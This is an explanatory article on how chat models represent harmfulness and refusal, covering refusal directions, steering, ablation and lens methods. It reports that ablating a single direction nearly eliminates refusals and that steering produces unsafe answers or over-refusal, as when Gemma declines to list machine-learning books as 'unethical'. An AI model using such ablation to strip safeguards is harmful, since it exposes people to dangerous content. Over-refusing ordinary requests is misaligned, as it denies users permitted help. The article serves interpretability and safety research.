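# How language models represent harmfulness, and how that representation relates to refusal

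## Directions in a model's activations and the one that controls refusal

Chat models are large language models trained to hold a conversation and to decline requests that could do harm. When a user asks how to build a bomb, the model answers with some variant of "I can't help with that". This refusal may follow from an internal signal that tracks whether a request is harmful. Or the model may have learned only to give a stock apology to requests worded in certain ways, without representing harm itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* whether models understand harmfulness "beyond just refusing".

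A model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether it detected harm in a request. Zhao and colleagues give the example "how to kill the lights in my room?" If a model refuses this harmless request, which is called over-refusal, it may have misread the request as violent, or the word "kill" may have triggered the refusal directly. The transcript would look the same either way. Similarly, a model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and complied anyway. Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its reply. In this context, a model's "perception" of harm means information about harm that an observer can read from the activations and that the model uses. The term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences.

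### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token position it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta), and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer makes two contributions. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position by itself. The layer adds both results to the vector already there:

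$$h_t^{\,l} = h_t^{\,l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\,l}$$

Here $h_t^{\,l}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$. The running sum is the residual stream. Because layers add to it and do not replace it, whatever an early layer writes remains available to later ones unless some layer cancels it, and a researcher can inspect or alter the stream at any depth. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word. (Applying the same matrix to a vector from inside the model gives the logit lens, a way of seeing which words that vector favours.)

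Attention only draws on earlier positions, so the vector at a given position can hold information about everything before it and nothing after it. The choice of where in the prompt to measure therefore matters a good deal. Chat models add a slight complication because the software always wraps the user's text in a chat template, a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start.

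Research on refusal often refers to two positions in this frame. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's text. The decision position is the last token of the whole prompt, at the end of the closing template tokens, where the model predicts the first word of its reply. The full request is available to the model at both positions, and only template tokens separate them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of those closing template tokens by giving three open models the instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly harmful requests, with and without them. Without the tokens, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 Instruct 8B. This suggests that part of the computation behind a refusal happens after the user's text has ended. It doesn't establish it, because a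 prompt without its usual template is also an unfamiliar input, which can disturb a model's behaviour for other reasons.

### Reading a direction

Much of this research rests on the idea that a model represents many properties of a text as directions in its activation space. Each direction is a vector, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the property is present. According to the summary of earlier work in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), researchers can use such directions to detect, amplify or suppress a behaviour or attribute.

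The measurement is a projection, which is the dot product $\hat r \cdot h$ of an activation $h$ and a direction $\hat r$ scaled to length one. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto the direction (1, 0). A projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, which makes prompts easy to compare, but it doesn't show what the direction represents.

Cosine similarity divides out the lengths and leaves only the angle between two vectors:

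$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}$$

The cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite), and in the toy example it is 0.6. Real values are often modest. When Zhao and colleagues compared new prompts with a refusal direction, the activations of refused instructions had an average cosine of 0.57 with it, and those of accepted instructions averaged −0.14. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same quantity to track how closely the activations from test questions align with refusal. The cosine measures the angle between two directions, not their effects, so two directions at a wide angle may still have the same effect on what the model writes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions for eleven kinds of refusal differ geometrically but produce much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal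 when added to the activations.

Where does a direction come from in the first place? The commonest recipe is the difference of means. One assembles two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in the property of interest, runs the model on all of them, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. Then one subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first:

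$$r^{\,l} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{\,l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{\,l}(x)$$

Averaging cancels out what varies from prompt to prompt within a set, such as the subject of a question, but any systematic difference between the sets survives the subtraction, whether or not the researcher intended it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computes a harm direction at the last instruction token from harmful and harmless instructions. In its data, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones (the others presumably ended in punctuation), so a direction meant to capture harm could easily capture punctuation. The paper stops using the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction. Few papers check for such differences, and the usual datasets were written by different people in different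 styles.

A linear probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a label from the activations. It finds the weighting of the activations that best separates the labels, whereas the difference of means only compares two averages. Researchers commonly fit a probe at every layer to see where information appears and fades. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of refusal across languages, a probe for the prompt's language, where chance was 17%, scored 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11, and 96% by layer 18. The middle layers of that model evidently carry much less information about the prompt's language.

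A probe can decode a label from the activations with high accuracy even if the model doesn't use that information, or if the probe has learned a property other than the intended one. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts distinguished malicious from benign text poorly once the researchers controlled for surface patterns. The probes had mostly learned trigger words and the phrasing typical of instructions in the malicious datasets. Near-perfect probe accuracy on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harmfulness.

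### Changing a direction

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) treats a prompt's score along a direction as evidence only that an observer can read harmfulness from the model's activations. To test whether the direction affects refusal, the researchers add or remove it and observe how the model replies.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If refusals rise, the direction is sufficient to produce them, at least at that strength. However, a large enough $\alpha$ can push activations into a region that no real prompt would reach, so the effect may reveal little about how the model normally works. The absence of an effect is also hard to interpret, because later layers can undo the change. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a harm direction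 injected at layer 10 faded away before it reached the output.

Ablation is the complementary test. It removes a direction from the computation and leaves the rest running. If a behaviour disappears while the model otherwise works normally, the behaviour depended on something along that direction. This is evidence of necessity, which is stronger than decodability, but it does not show what the direction represented. Similarly, if cutting a wire silences an alarm, the alarm needed the wire, but the wire could have carried either the smoke detector's reading or the command to ring.

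### The 2024 finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and most later work starts from their result. They first looked for a circuit, the specific attention heads and neurons that produce a refusal. They write in their preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, that this search yielded rough outlines and little insight. So they moved to a higher level of description and looked for features, which are properties that the activations represent.

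They hypothesized that refusal passes through a bottleneck. Requests for malware, phishing emails and explosives differ on the surface, but they might all activate a single intermediate feature that puts the model in a refusing mode for the rest of its reply. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal across the whole range of harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

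To find a candidate direction, the researchers contrasted harmful instructions from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023) with harmless everyday instructions from Alpaca, a large dataset. They took the difference of means at each layer and kept the direction that did best on a separate set of validation prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that this direction came from the decision position in nine of the thirteen models and from a neighbouring token near the end of the prompt in the other four. Plots of the activations gave some independent support. At middle to late layers, the activations varied most along the axis that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and beyond a certain layer this axis coincided with the difference of means.

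The thirteen models were open chat models from several families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For the ablation test, the researchers used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten categories from disinformation to physical harm. They scored each reply twice, once by searching for phrases typical of refusals and once with Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They needed the second score because a model could stop saying "I'm sorry" and still not provide what was asked for. Refusals fell sharply across the families. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01, and the safety check showed that the content of the replies had changed too.

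The researchers also ran the opposite test, on 128 harmless Alpaca instructions. They raised each prompt's projection onto the direction to the average they had measured on harmful prompts. Projections of this size occur in ordinary use, which partly addresses the concern about unnatural interventions. The models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list five books on machine learning, saying this "would be unethical and potentially harmful", and it would not explain why gamification matters in education, saying that gamification can be addictive. The preview post credits Zou and colleagues with earlier steering towards refusal. In 2023 they added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B, which raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The new work found a larger and more consistent effect, and its most important contribution was the evidence from ablation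 that refusal depended on a single direction.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The preview post warned that the pattern might not hold for later models with different training, and some of the later evidence supports this. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and found that the reasoning disrupts simple steering. *Minionese* (2026) notes that the original demonstration was in English, and describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to mediate refusal. These findings don't overturn the observation that, in the chat models of 2024, one direction gave an experimenter control over refusal in both senses.

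### Harm or refusal

The direction's control over refusal fits both explanations for the stock apology. The direction might be the model's harm signal, which leads to refusal, or it might equally be the decision to refuse, which some other signal triggers. The preview post calls the vector a "refusal direction" for convenience and allows that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something that no human concept fits.

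Harmful prompts that a chat model refuses differ from harmless prompts that it answers in both their harmfulness and the model's response, so comparing the two sets confounds harmfulness with refusal. Arditi and colleagues filtered their prompts to make the match cleaner, keeping harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. *Beyond a Single Direction* likewise builds its harmful set from instructions the model refuses. Selecting prompts this way is sensible for finding a strong direction, but it completely confounds harmfulness with refusal.

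A little algebra shows why more data would not help. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of independent parts:

$$h = c + H\,a + R\,b + \text{noise}$$

Here $H$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 if the model is going to refuse and 0 otherwise, $a$ is what the model adds for harm, and $b$ is what it adds for refusal. In the standard contrast, the first set has $H = R = 1$ and the second has $H = R = 0$, so the difference of means is $a + b$. A larger sample reduces the noise but does not separate $a$ from $b$. Steering with this difference adds both, so a rise in refusals could come from $b$ acting directly or from $a$ acting through later layers that turn perceived harm into a refusal. Likewise, if ablating the combined direction reduces refusals, the drop could come from weakening either part.

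Labelling the sets by refusal instead of harmfulness does not by itself remove harm from the comparison, because models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts refused with non-refused prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. If a share $p_1$ of the refused prompts and a share $p_0$ of the others are harmful, the difference of means is $b + (p_1 - p_0)\,a$. Harm drops out only when the two shares are equal. To isolate either part, a researcher needs harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers, which the usual filter discards.

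Papers use different names for directions they compute in similar ways. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* subtracts the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones and calls the result a "harmfulness direction". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does the same kind of subtraction, with 450 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca, but calls the result a "refusal direction". Both cite Arditi and colleagues for the method. Readers need to check which prompts and token position a paper used before concluding what its direction represents.

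Some details of the 2024 work support each interpretation. Gemma cited harm when it refused, as one would expect if steering had made machine learning books look dangerous to the model. But a bare signal to refuse would probably produce the same sentences, because trained refusals usually mention harm and ethics. An appendix to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that the direction is also present in base models, which have not yet been trained to chat or to refuse. The direction therefore seems to predate the behaviour it controls, which favours harm or something near it. However, AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in style, and a base model would represent that difference too. The selection method favours $b$, because the researchers chose the direction by its effect on refusal and mostly took it from the decision position, where one would expect a signal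 about the coming reply to be strongest.

Earlier findings suggested that harm and refusal might be separate quantities. Zou and colleagues extracted harmfulness directions from Vicuna 13B that classified requests with high accuracy. According to the preview post, the directions remained accurate when the researchers appended jailbreak suffixes, strings of text designed to get a harmful request past a model's refusals, even though the refusal rate changed. The post also describes 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, barely affected the separation between harmful and harmless inputs. Instead, it moved the activations along a different direction that influenced refusal more directly.

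Zhao and colleagues observe that later papers still often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, and that at least one interpreted ablating it as making the model mistake a harmful input for a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues measured at the last instruction token as well as at the decision position, included the awkward cases that had been left out, and found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

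## What it means for a direction to read as illegal, crime or violence

A difference of means gives a direction but doesn't identify what it represents. Zhao and colleagues call theirs a harmfulness direction because of the prompts they compared, but two sets of prompts can differ in ways that nobody intended. A quick way to check the label is to see which words in the model's vocabulary the direction favours. For some directions built from harmful and harmless requests, the list includes "illegal", "unethical" and "prohibited". This doesn't establish that the model has classified the request as harmful, because the matrix multiplication that produces the list would return twenty words for any vector, and the same words can come up for several reasons.

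### From a vector to a ranked list of words

In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the last step of a language model's computation to vectors from its middle layers. Normally, this step normalises the vector from the final layer and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the matrix has 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers each. The dot product of the normalised vector with a row is that token's score, or logit.

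The lens puts some other vector through the same two operations. It might be an activation from layer 10, a difference of means, or the output of a single component. The researcher then sorts the tokens by score and looks at the top ten or twenty. For the normalisation that the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models use, the score of token $w$ is

$$\text{score}(w) = u_w \cdot \left(\frac{v}{\mathrm{RMS}(v)} \odot g\right)$$

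Here $v$ is the vector, $u_w$ is the row for the token, and $\mathrm{RMS}(v)$ is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates. The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate is multiplied by its own learned weight from $g$. Miyashita (2026) points out in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* that dividing by the root mean square discards the vector's length, so only its direction affects which tokens score highest.

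A model with three dimensions and four tokens is enough to show how this works. Its weights $g$ are all 1, and the table omits the division because it scales every score by the same factor.

| Token | Its row | Score of (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) | Score with the sign flipped | Score of (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | (2, 0, 0) | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| crime | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| sorry | (0, 2, 0) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
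| recipe | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The direction (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) reads as "illegal" and "crime". Doubling it would double all four scores without changing their order. Flipping its sign reverses the order, so "recipe" comes first. A researcher who subtracts the harmful average from the harmless one, instead of the other way round, gets the flipped vector and would find "illegal" and "crime" at the bottom of the list.

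A token's score depends on the length of its row as well as the angle between that row and the direction. In the example, "illegal" and "crime" have nearly equal cosines, 0.80 and 0.79, but "illegal" scores clearly higher because its row is longer. The order of words in a reading is therefore a poor guide to small differences in meaning.

The third coordinate of the direction does not affect the list, because every row has a zero there. That coordinate makes up more than a third of the vector's squared length, and the model's other layers could use it for anything. The direction (0, 0, 1) is nonzero only in this coordinate, so it scores zero on every token.

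Real output matrices rarely ignore a direction this completely, but they respond to some directions far more strongly than to others. Miyashita broke down the output matrices of three models into their main directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the matrix amplifies the strongest of these by a factor of about 410, the next by 107, and the twentieth by about 32. The strongest direction mostly favours old English spellings with the long s, a letter that printers stopped using around 1800. Miyashita attributes this to digitised historical books in the training data. A vector with a modest component along that direction could read as antique spelling, whatever its function in the model. The lens returns a top twenty for any vector, so its output wouldn't reveal the problem.

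Miyashita also found that Gemma's output matrix had nearly the same structure before and after chat training. So, at least for this model, the lens maps directions to words in much the same way in the base and chat versions, and that mapping was in place before the model learned to refuse anything.

### Directions that become readable through an attention head

A direction that reads as nothing under the output matrix may still affect what the model writes, because later layers can transform it first. Suppose the toy model has an attention head that moves the third coordinate to the first. The head turns (0, 0, 1), which reads as nothing, into (1, 0, 0), which reads as "illegal" because it scores 2 on that word, 1.5 on "crime", 0 on "sorry" and −1 on "recipe".

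Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) report the same effect in real models in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model, they took the difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors by gradient descent, one to raise the probability of example replies that show the desired behaviour (next-token training) and one to raise the probability of a desired reply relative to an undesired one (preference training). All the vectors control refusal well. In Gemma, adding the difference of means made the model refuse all of the harmless test prompts, and subtracting it made the model give unsafe answers to 80% of the harmful ones.

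Applied directly to the vectors, the logit lens produced noise for Gemma's next-token vector and Llama's difference of means, but "illegal" for Qwen's difference of means. Cheng and colleagues then worked out what each attention head does with a vector.

A head performs two separate computations. Its query and key matrices set the attention pattern, which is the weight that the head gives to each earlier position. Its value and output matrices determine what it copies from those positions and in what form it writes the result to the residual stream. When an experimenter adds a vector $s$ with strength $\alpha$ at every position, the output of head $j$ at position $t$ becomes

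$$\text{(what it copies from the existing activations)} \;+\; \alpha\, c_t\, v^{\,j}, \qquad v^{\,j} = (s \odot g)\,W_{OV}^{\,j}$$

Here $W_{OV}^{\,j}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, $g$ now stands for the weights of that layer's own normalisation, and $c_t$ is a positive number. The added term is this simple because the head takes a weighted average over positions that all contain the same added vector. Wherever the head attends, the average is that vector, apart from its scale. The prompt can therefore change $c_t$ but not the direction of $v^{\,j}$. Since the lens ignores length, it gives the same reading of $v^{\,j}$ for every prompt.

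The table below shows the first four of the top twenty tokens for the raw vector and for the same vector after it passes through one head, with translations in brackets. The full lists are in an appendix to the paper.

| Vector | Raw | After one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, next-token training | disambiguazione, httphttps, Lähteet, bpy | prohibition, a row of number signs, DockStyle, forbidding |
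| Llama 3.2 3B, difference of means | istan, nowhere, sympath, Raymond | forbidden, prohibited, neither, forbid |
| Qwen 3 8B, difference of means | illegal, 合法 (lawful), 违法 (unlawful), unethical | 严禁 (strictly forbidden), 禁止 (prohibit), forbidden, prohibited |

Most of the Chinese words come from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's lists mix Chinese and English, which suggests that the vector relates more to the idea of something forbidden than to any particular English word.

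The paper's figures show tokens that the researchers picked by hand from each top twenty, and the full lists are less tidy. For one Gemma head, the figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the other tokens on its list include "ciudad", "jButton" and fragments of several languages, so that reading is close to noise. The list for the Gemma head in the table is much more convincing, because half of its twenty tokens are forms of "prohibit" or "forbid", including the Chinese character 禁. This is very unlikely to be luck, given a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The same head also gave synonyms of "forbidden" for all three of Gemma's steering vectors.

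These words could, however, come from the head rather than the direction. A head can write only to a limited part of the residual stream, and one that specialises in prohibition might turn many unrelated vectors into "forbidden". Reading a few random vectors through the same heads would test this, but Cheng and colleagues don't report such a control.

Some heads give a readable list only after a change of sign. In layer 22 of Qwen, one head turns the steering vector into "strictly forbidden" and "illegal", and another gives nearly the same list once its sign is flipped. The two heads partly work against each other. Cheng and colleagues found a similar head in Gemma with a strongly negative importance score, meaning that it pushed against the steered behaviour. This causal evidence agrees with the flipped reading. They suggest that steering vectors are somewhat inefficient because representing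 a concept well in some heads forces others to represent its opposite. Without such causal evidence, flipping signs just gives a researcher two chances to find a meaningful list.

The researchers also blocked parts of the computation while steering with the difference of means, because the readings alone do not show that these heads matter for refusal. They measured the attack success rate, the share of replies that were not refusals, on harmful and harmless prompts.

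| What they blocked | Average change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The vector's influence on attention patterns | 8.83 points |
| Its influence on the value path, direct and indirect | 64 points |
| Only its direct contribution to the value path | 47 points |
| Its direct contribution to the MLPs | 45.17 points |

The paper gives these figures as percentages, but they are percentage points, because each is a difference between two rates. Steering had moved the rate by about 89 points on average, so freezing the attention patterns removed about a tenth of the effect, and freezing the value path removed about seven tenths. With the value path frozen, Llama answered 99% of the harmless prompts that steering had made it refuse.

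These results make the readings more relevant, because the vectors $v^{\,j}$ that read as "forbidden" belong to a path that carries much of the effect. However, the ablation removes each $v^{\,j}$ whole, so the readable part may not be the part that produces the effect. The MLPs matter about as much as the direct value path, and Cheng and colleagues did not analyse them closely. The small role of attention patterns may also be partly due to the method. When an experimenter adds the vector at every position, a head picks it up wherever it attends. In an ordinary request, the information about harm sits at particular positions, and a head has to attend to them to pass it on.

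Another result from the same study suggests why a raw vector can read as noise and still steer the model. The researchers set most of each vector's coordinates to zero, keeping those to which the steered behaviour was most sensitive. Llama's difference-of-means vector worked about as well with 83.5% of its coordinates set to zero. The logit lens adds up contributions from every coordinate, so those that don't affect refusal may obscure the ones that do. Applying the lens to the reduced vectors would be an easy way to test this.

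### Topic, judgement or coming words

Even if a direction's reading is clean and "illegal" is the top word, it could have one of three meanings. The text may be about law and crime, the model may have classified the request as something one should not do, or the model may be about to write the word "illegal". Only in the second case does the model represent the request as harmful.

A question about how courts define burglary and a request for help with a burglary share a topic. The usual contrast between harmful prompts and everyday instructions does little to remove that topic from the resulting vector, because everyday instructions presumably rarely mention crime. The vector may therefore represent the general subject of what the law allows. Qwen's raw vector fits this interpretation rather well, since its top twenty tokens include "lawful", "legality", "ethical" and "safe" alongside "illegal"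 and "unethical".

But the lens is bad at separating a word from its opposite. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar rows in the output matrix, and "legal" and "illegal" occur in very similar contexts. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Miyashita found a single direction that favours both "auditor" and the tokens "imperson" and "sabot", the beginnings of "impersonate" and "sabotage". So a vector that represents a firm judgement that something is illegal could also favour "lawful".

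Other lists look more like judgements. One head in layer 23 of Qwen turns the steering vector into "endanger", "irresponsible", 滥用 (misuse), 后果 (consequences) and 可能导致 (may lead to). These words evaluate an act or predict its results, and they are not specific to any one kind of crime. We would expect such words if the vector carried an assessment of harm, but models also use them to explain a refusal.

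The words read from these vectors are especially likely to come from the reply the model is about to give, because the vectors are taken at or near the end of the prompt. Gemma's difference of means comes from the decision position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. Llama's comes from four tokens before the end of the prompt and Qwen's from eight, both after the user's text has ended. Some of the heads produce words that make sense only as parts of a reply. A late Gemma head gives "wouldn", "don" and "isn", which lack only the final "'t", and a head in Qwen's layer 35 gives 但这 (but this), "This" and "But". When Cheng and colleagues added up the contributions of all the Gemma heads, the resulting list included 对不起 (sorry). In a refusal that begins "I can't help with that, because it is illegal", the word "illegal" comes several words after the start, and the model may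 prepare it in advance.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the readings contain both harmfulness and refusal, and take this as support for earlier work that found the two intertwined. Their method would also produce this mixture if the model represented the two separately, because their prompt sets, like those of Arditi and colleagues, confound harm with refusal.

Prompts that distinguish the three meanings would be more informative than longer word lists. Examples include a harmless question about criminal law, which has the topic without the harm, and a request for help in frightening a former partner, which is harmful but need not contain any legal terms. To test whether a direction only makes words like "illegal" more likely, a researcher can ask for an answer that wouldn't include them, such as a number or a choice between two letters. If steering along the direction changes that answer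 as a change in perceived harm would, the direction does more than make those words more likely. The steering tests in the next section use this idea.

### Naming a feature by the texts that activate it

The logit lens describes a direction by its output, but researchers can also collect the texts on which the direction is most active and look for what they have in common. They commonly do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

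Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built such features into a reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. A reward model scores the replies of a chat model during training, so that the chat model learns to write replies that people prefer. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the activation at the last token of each sentence in order to capture the meaning of whole sentences. They then removed all the layers above it. What remains computes the reward as a weighted sum,

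$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight learned from human preferences.

To name the features, the researchers ran the model on a separate set of questions and replies, recorded which texts activated each feature, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe those texts. GPT-4o connected feature 11941 with violence, crime and preparations for harm, and the paper lists it as "Violence and crime". The published excerpts include advice on choosing a knife and on getting rid of a weapon. The feature's weight is $-5.76 \times 10^{-4}$, so activating it lowers the reward.

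This feature has no list of promoted tokens because the model has no output matrix. Its name comes entirely from its input, and its weight gives its exact effect. In a chat model, a token list is easy to get, but a feature's full effect is harder to determine because it passes through every later layer.

Naming a feature from the texts that activate it also has problems, because the label here depends on GPT-4o's summary of a limited sample. GPT-4o's description of feature 11941 mentions a few texts about cultural references and safety equipment, which do not fit the feature's name well. Another feature is named "Ethical considerations", but one of its three published excerpts is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not guarantee that features match human concepts.

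It is again unclear whether the feature represents a topic or a judgement. All three published excerpts for feature 11941 give instructions for doing harm, but three excerpts are too few to tell whether a news report about a stabbing would activate it as strongly. The negative weight doesn't resolve this either, because people may have preferred replies that avoided violence altogether.

The two kinds of name can differ without either being wrong. For example, a feature that is active on instructions for making weapons and promotes the token "sorry" could be named for weapons, based on its input, or for apology, based on its output. The input is better evidence of what the model has detected, while the output is better evidence of what it will do next. Zhang and colleagues chose the middle of the network partly because earlier research had found that early layers mainly assemble tokens into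 words while late layers shape the prediction of the next token. Promoted tokens are therefore probably least informative about features in early layers. A convincing case that a direction carries perceived harm would show that it is active on harmful requests whatever their wording, and that its effects on the reply make sense if the model has detected the harm.

### Violence words and religious identity

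It is easiest to mistake an association for a judgement when the association is a prejudice. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) describes the best-known example. In 2021, Abid and colleagues found that 66% of GPT-3's continuations of text about Muslims referred to violence. GPT-3 was an early OpenAI model that continued text and had not been trained to refuse.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, propose to look for this association inside newer models with the logit lens. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the identity they mention, such as "A Muslim man walks into a convenience store carrying a backpack" and the same sentence about a Christian man. They define a set of 24 violence tokens from stems such as "terror", "bomb", "weapon" and "kill". At each layer $l$, they turn the lens scores into probabilities $P^{(l)}$ and compare the two versions:

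$$\lambda^{(l)} = \log \frac{P^{(l)}(\text{violence tokens} \mid \text{Muslim version})}{P^{(l)}(\text{violence tokens} \mid \text{control version})}$$

A positive value means the lens gives more probability to violence tokens for the Muslim version. The draft describes its numerical results as placeholders pending replication, so it has no findings yet. Its design still shows how a reading could mislead.

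A positive $\lambda$ has at least three possible sources. The training data may contain many news reports in which the word "Muslim" appears near "attack", including reports of attacks on mosques. The model may treat the man as a threat, or it may be about to continue the story with a robbery. A count of violence tokens doesn't distinguish the attacker from the victim. $\lambda$ also doesn't show how large the probabilities are. It is 0.69 whether violence tokens have a probability of 0.2% in one version and 0.1% in the other, or 20% and 10%. An auditor therefore can't conclude from $\lambda$ alone that the model perceives danger.

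Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, counted the autoencoder features that neutral sentences about religions, such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", share with violence prompts containing words like "terrorist" and "extremist". Islam shared the most features with the violence prompts in all five models they examined. In Gemma 2 2B it shared 45, while the other four religions shared 36 or 37 each. In Llama 3.1 8B it shared 12, one more than the next highest religion.

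They also searched the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features for words such as "crime" and "shooting". The share of texts containing these words was highest for Islam in the three Gemma models and for Hinduism in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but it never exceeded 7.13%. The association seems real but mostly small, and it varies with the model and the measure. "This is the Quran" is a neutral statement, not a request, so the shared features can hardly be a response to harm in it. They may have more to do with news coverage.

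Such an association need not lead to a worse decision either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, on loan applications that differed in the applicant's religion. The model slightly favoured Muslim applicants over Jewish and Buddhist ones, and applicants with Muslim names over those with Christian names. The paper suggests that the difference from earlier findings on violence might come from the type of task or from training for fairness in financial decisions. The comparison is loose because the features were measured in other models. Still, the result is a good reason to check a model's behaviour before assuming that violence words in a reading predict its decisions about a person.

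The same problem affects harm readings of ordinary requests. If a model's harmfulness direction favours "terror" and "weapon", a harmless question about a mosque might score slightly higher on it than one about a church. The model could actually perceive the mosque question as more harmful, which would be prejudice, or the higher score could come from a topic component that the model never uses to judge requests.

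### Lenses that account for the later layers

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it came from the final layer. Two later methods try to correct this.

For each layer, the tuned lens learns a matrix and an offset that translate the layer's activations into the form used by the output matrix. In the toy model, a good translation could move the third coordinate to the first, and (0, 0, 1) would then read as "illegal" without anyone having to find the right attention head. But the translation is trained to match the model's final predictions. A tuned lens should therefore be better at revealing the coming words, but nothing in this training specifically teaches it to separate them from a judgement about the request.

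*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a newer method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input of a function changes each output. According to Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's causal effect on the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

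In the toy example, slightly increasing the third coordinate would raise the score of "illegal" through the head, so the Jacobian lens would give (0, 0, 1) a nonzero reading where the logit lens gives zero. The Jacobian lens would also solve part of the problem that Cheng and colleagues addressed head by head, because it includes effects on the output through every path in the later layers, MLPs as well as attention. But because it averages over contexts, a direction that leads to "illegal" in some contexts and to something else in others could get a weak or unclear reading. Harmfulness might behave this way if it leads to a refusal in one setting and a warning in another.

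The Jacobian lens is more useful for studying perception because it detects concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which is a broader property than being about to write a particular word. But it still describes a vector by the words it leads to. A vector that leads to "illegal" may represent a judgment that the request is wrong, or only that the question is about the law. Distinguishing the two requires prompts in which topic and harm vary independently.

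The Anthropic paper compares the representations that this lens picks out with the "global workspace", a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate these representations in a band of intermediate layers. On Bownds's account, most of the model's processing lies outside this reportable set. Whether or not the model is conscious, a harm signal could then influence refusal without favouring any particular word, so a reading without "illegal" would be weak evidence that the model had failed to detect the harm.

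## How a direction is shown to carry the perception of harm

Researchers can't tell from word lists whether a direction carries a request's topic, a judgement about the request or the wording of the coming refusal, so they run experiments that vary the request, the reply and the direction itself. If a direction passed three increasingly demanding tests, there would be good reason to think it carries the model's perception of harm.

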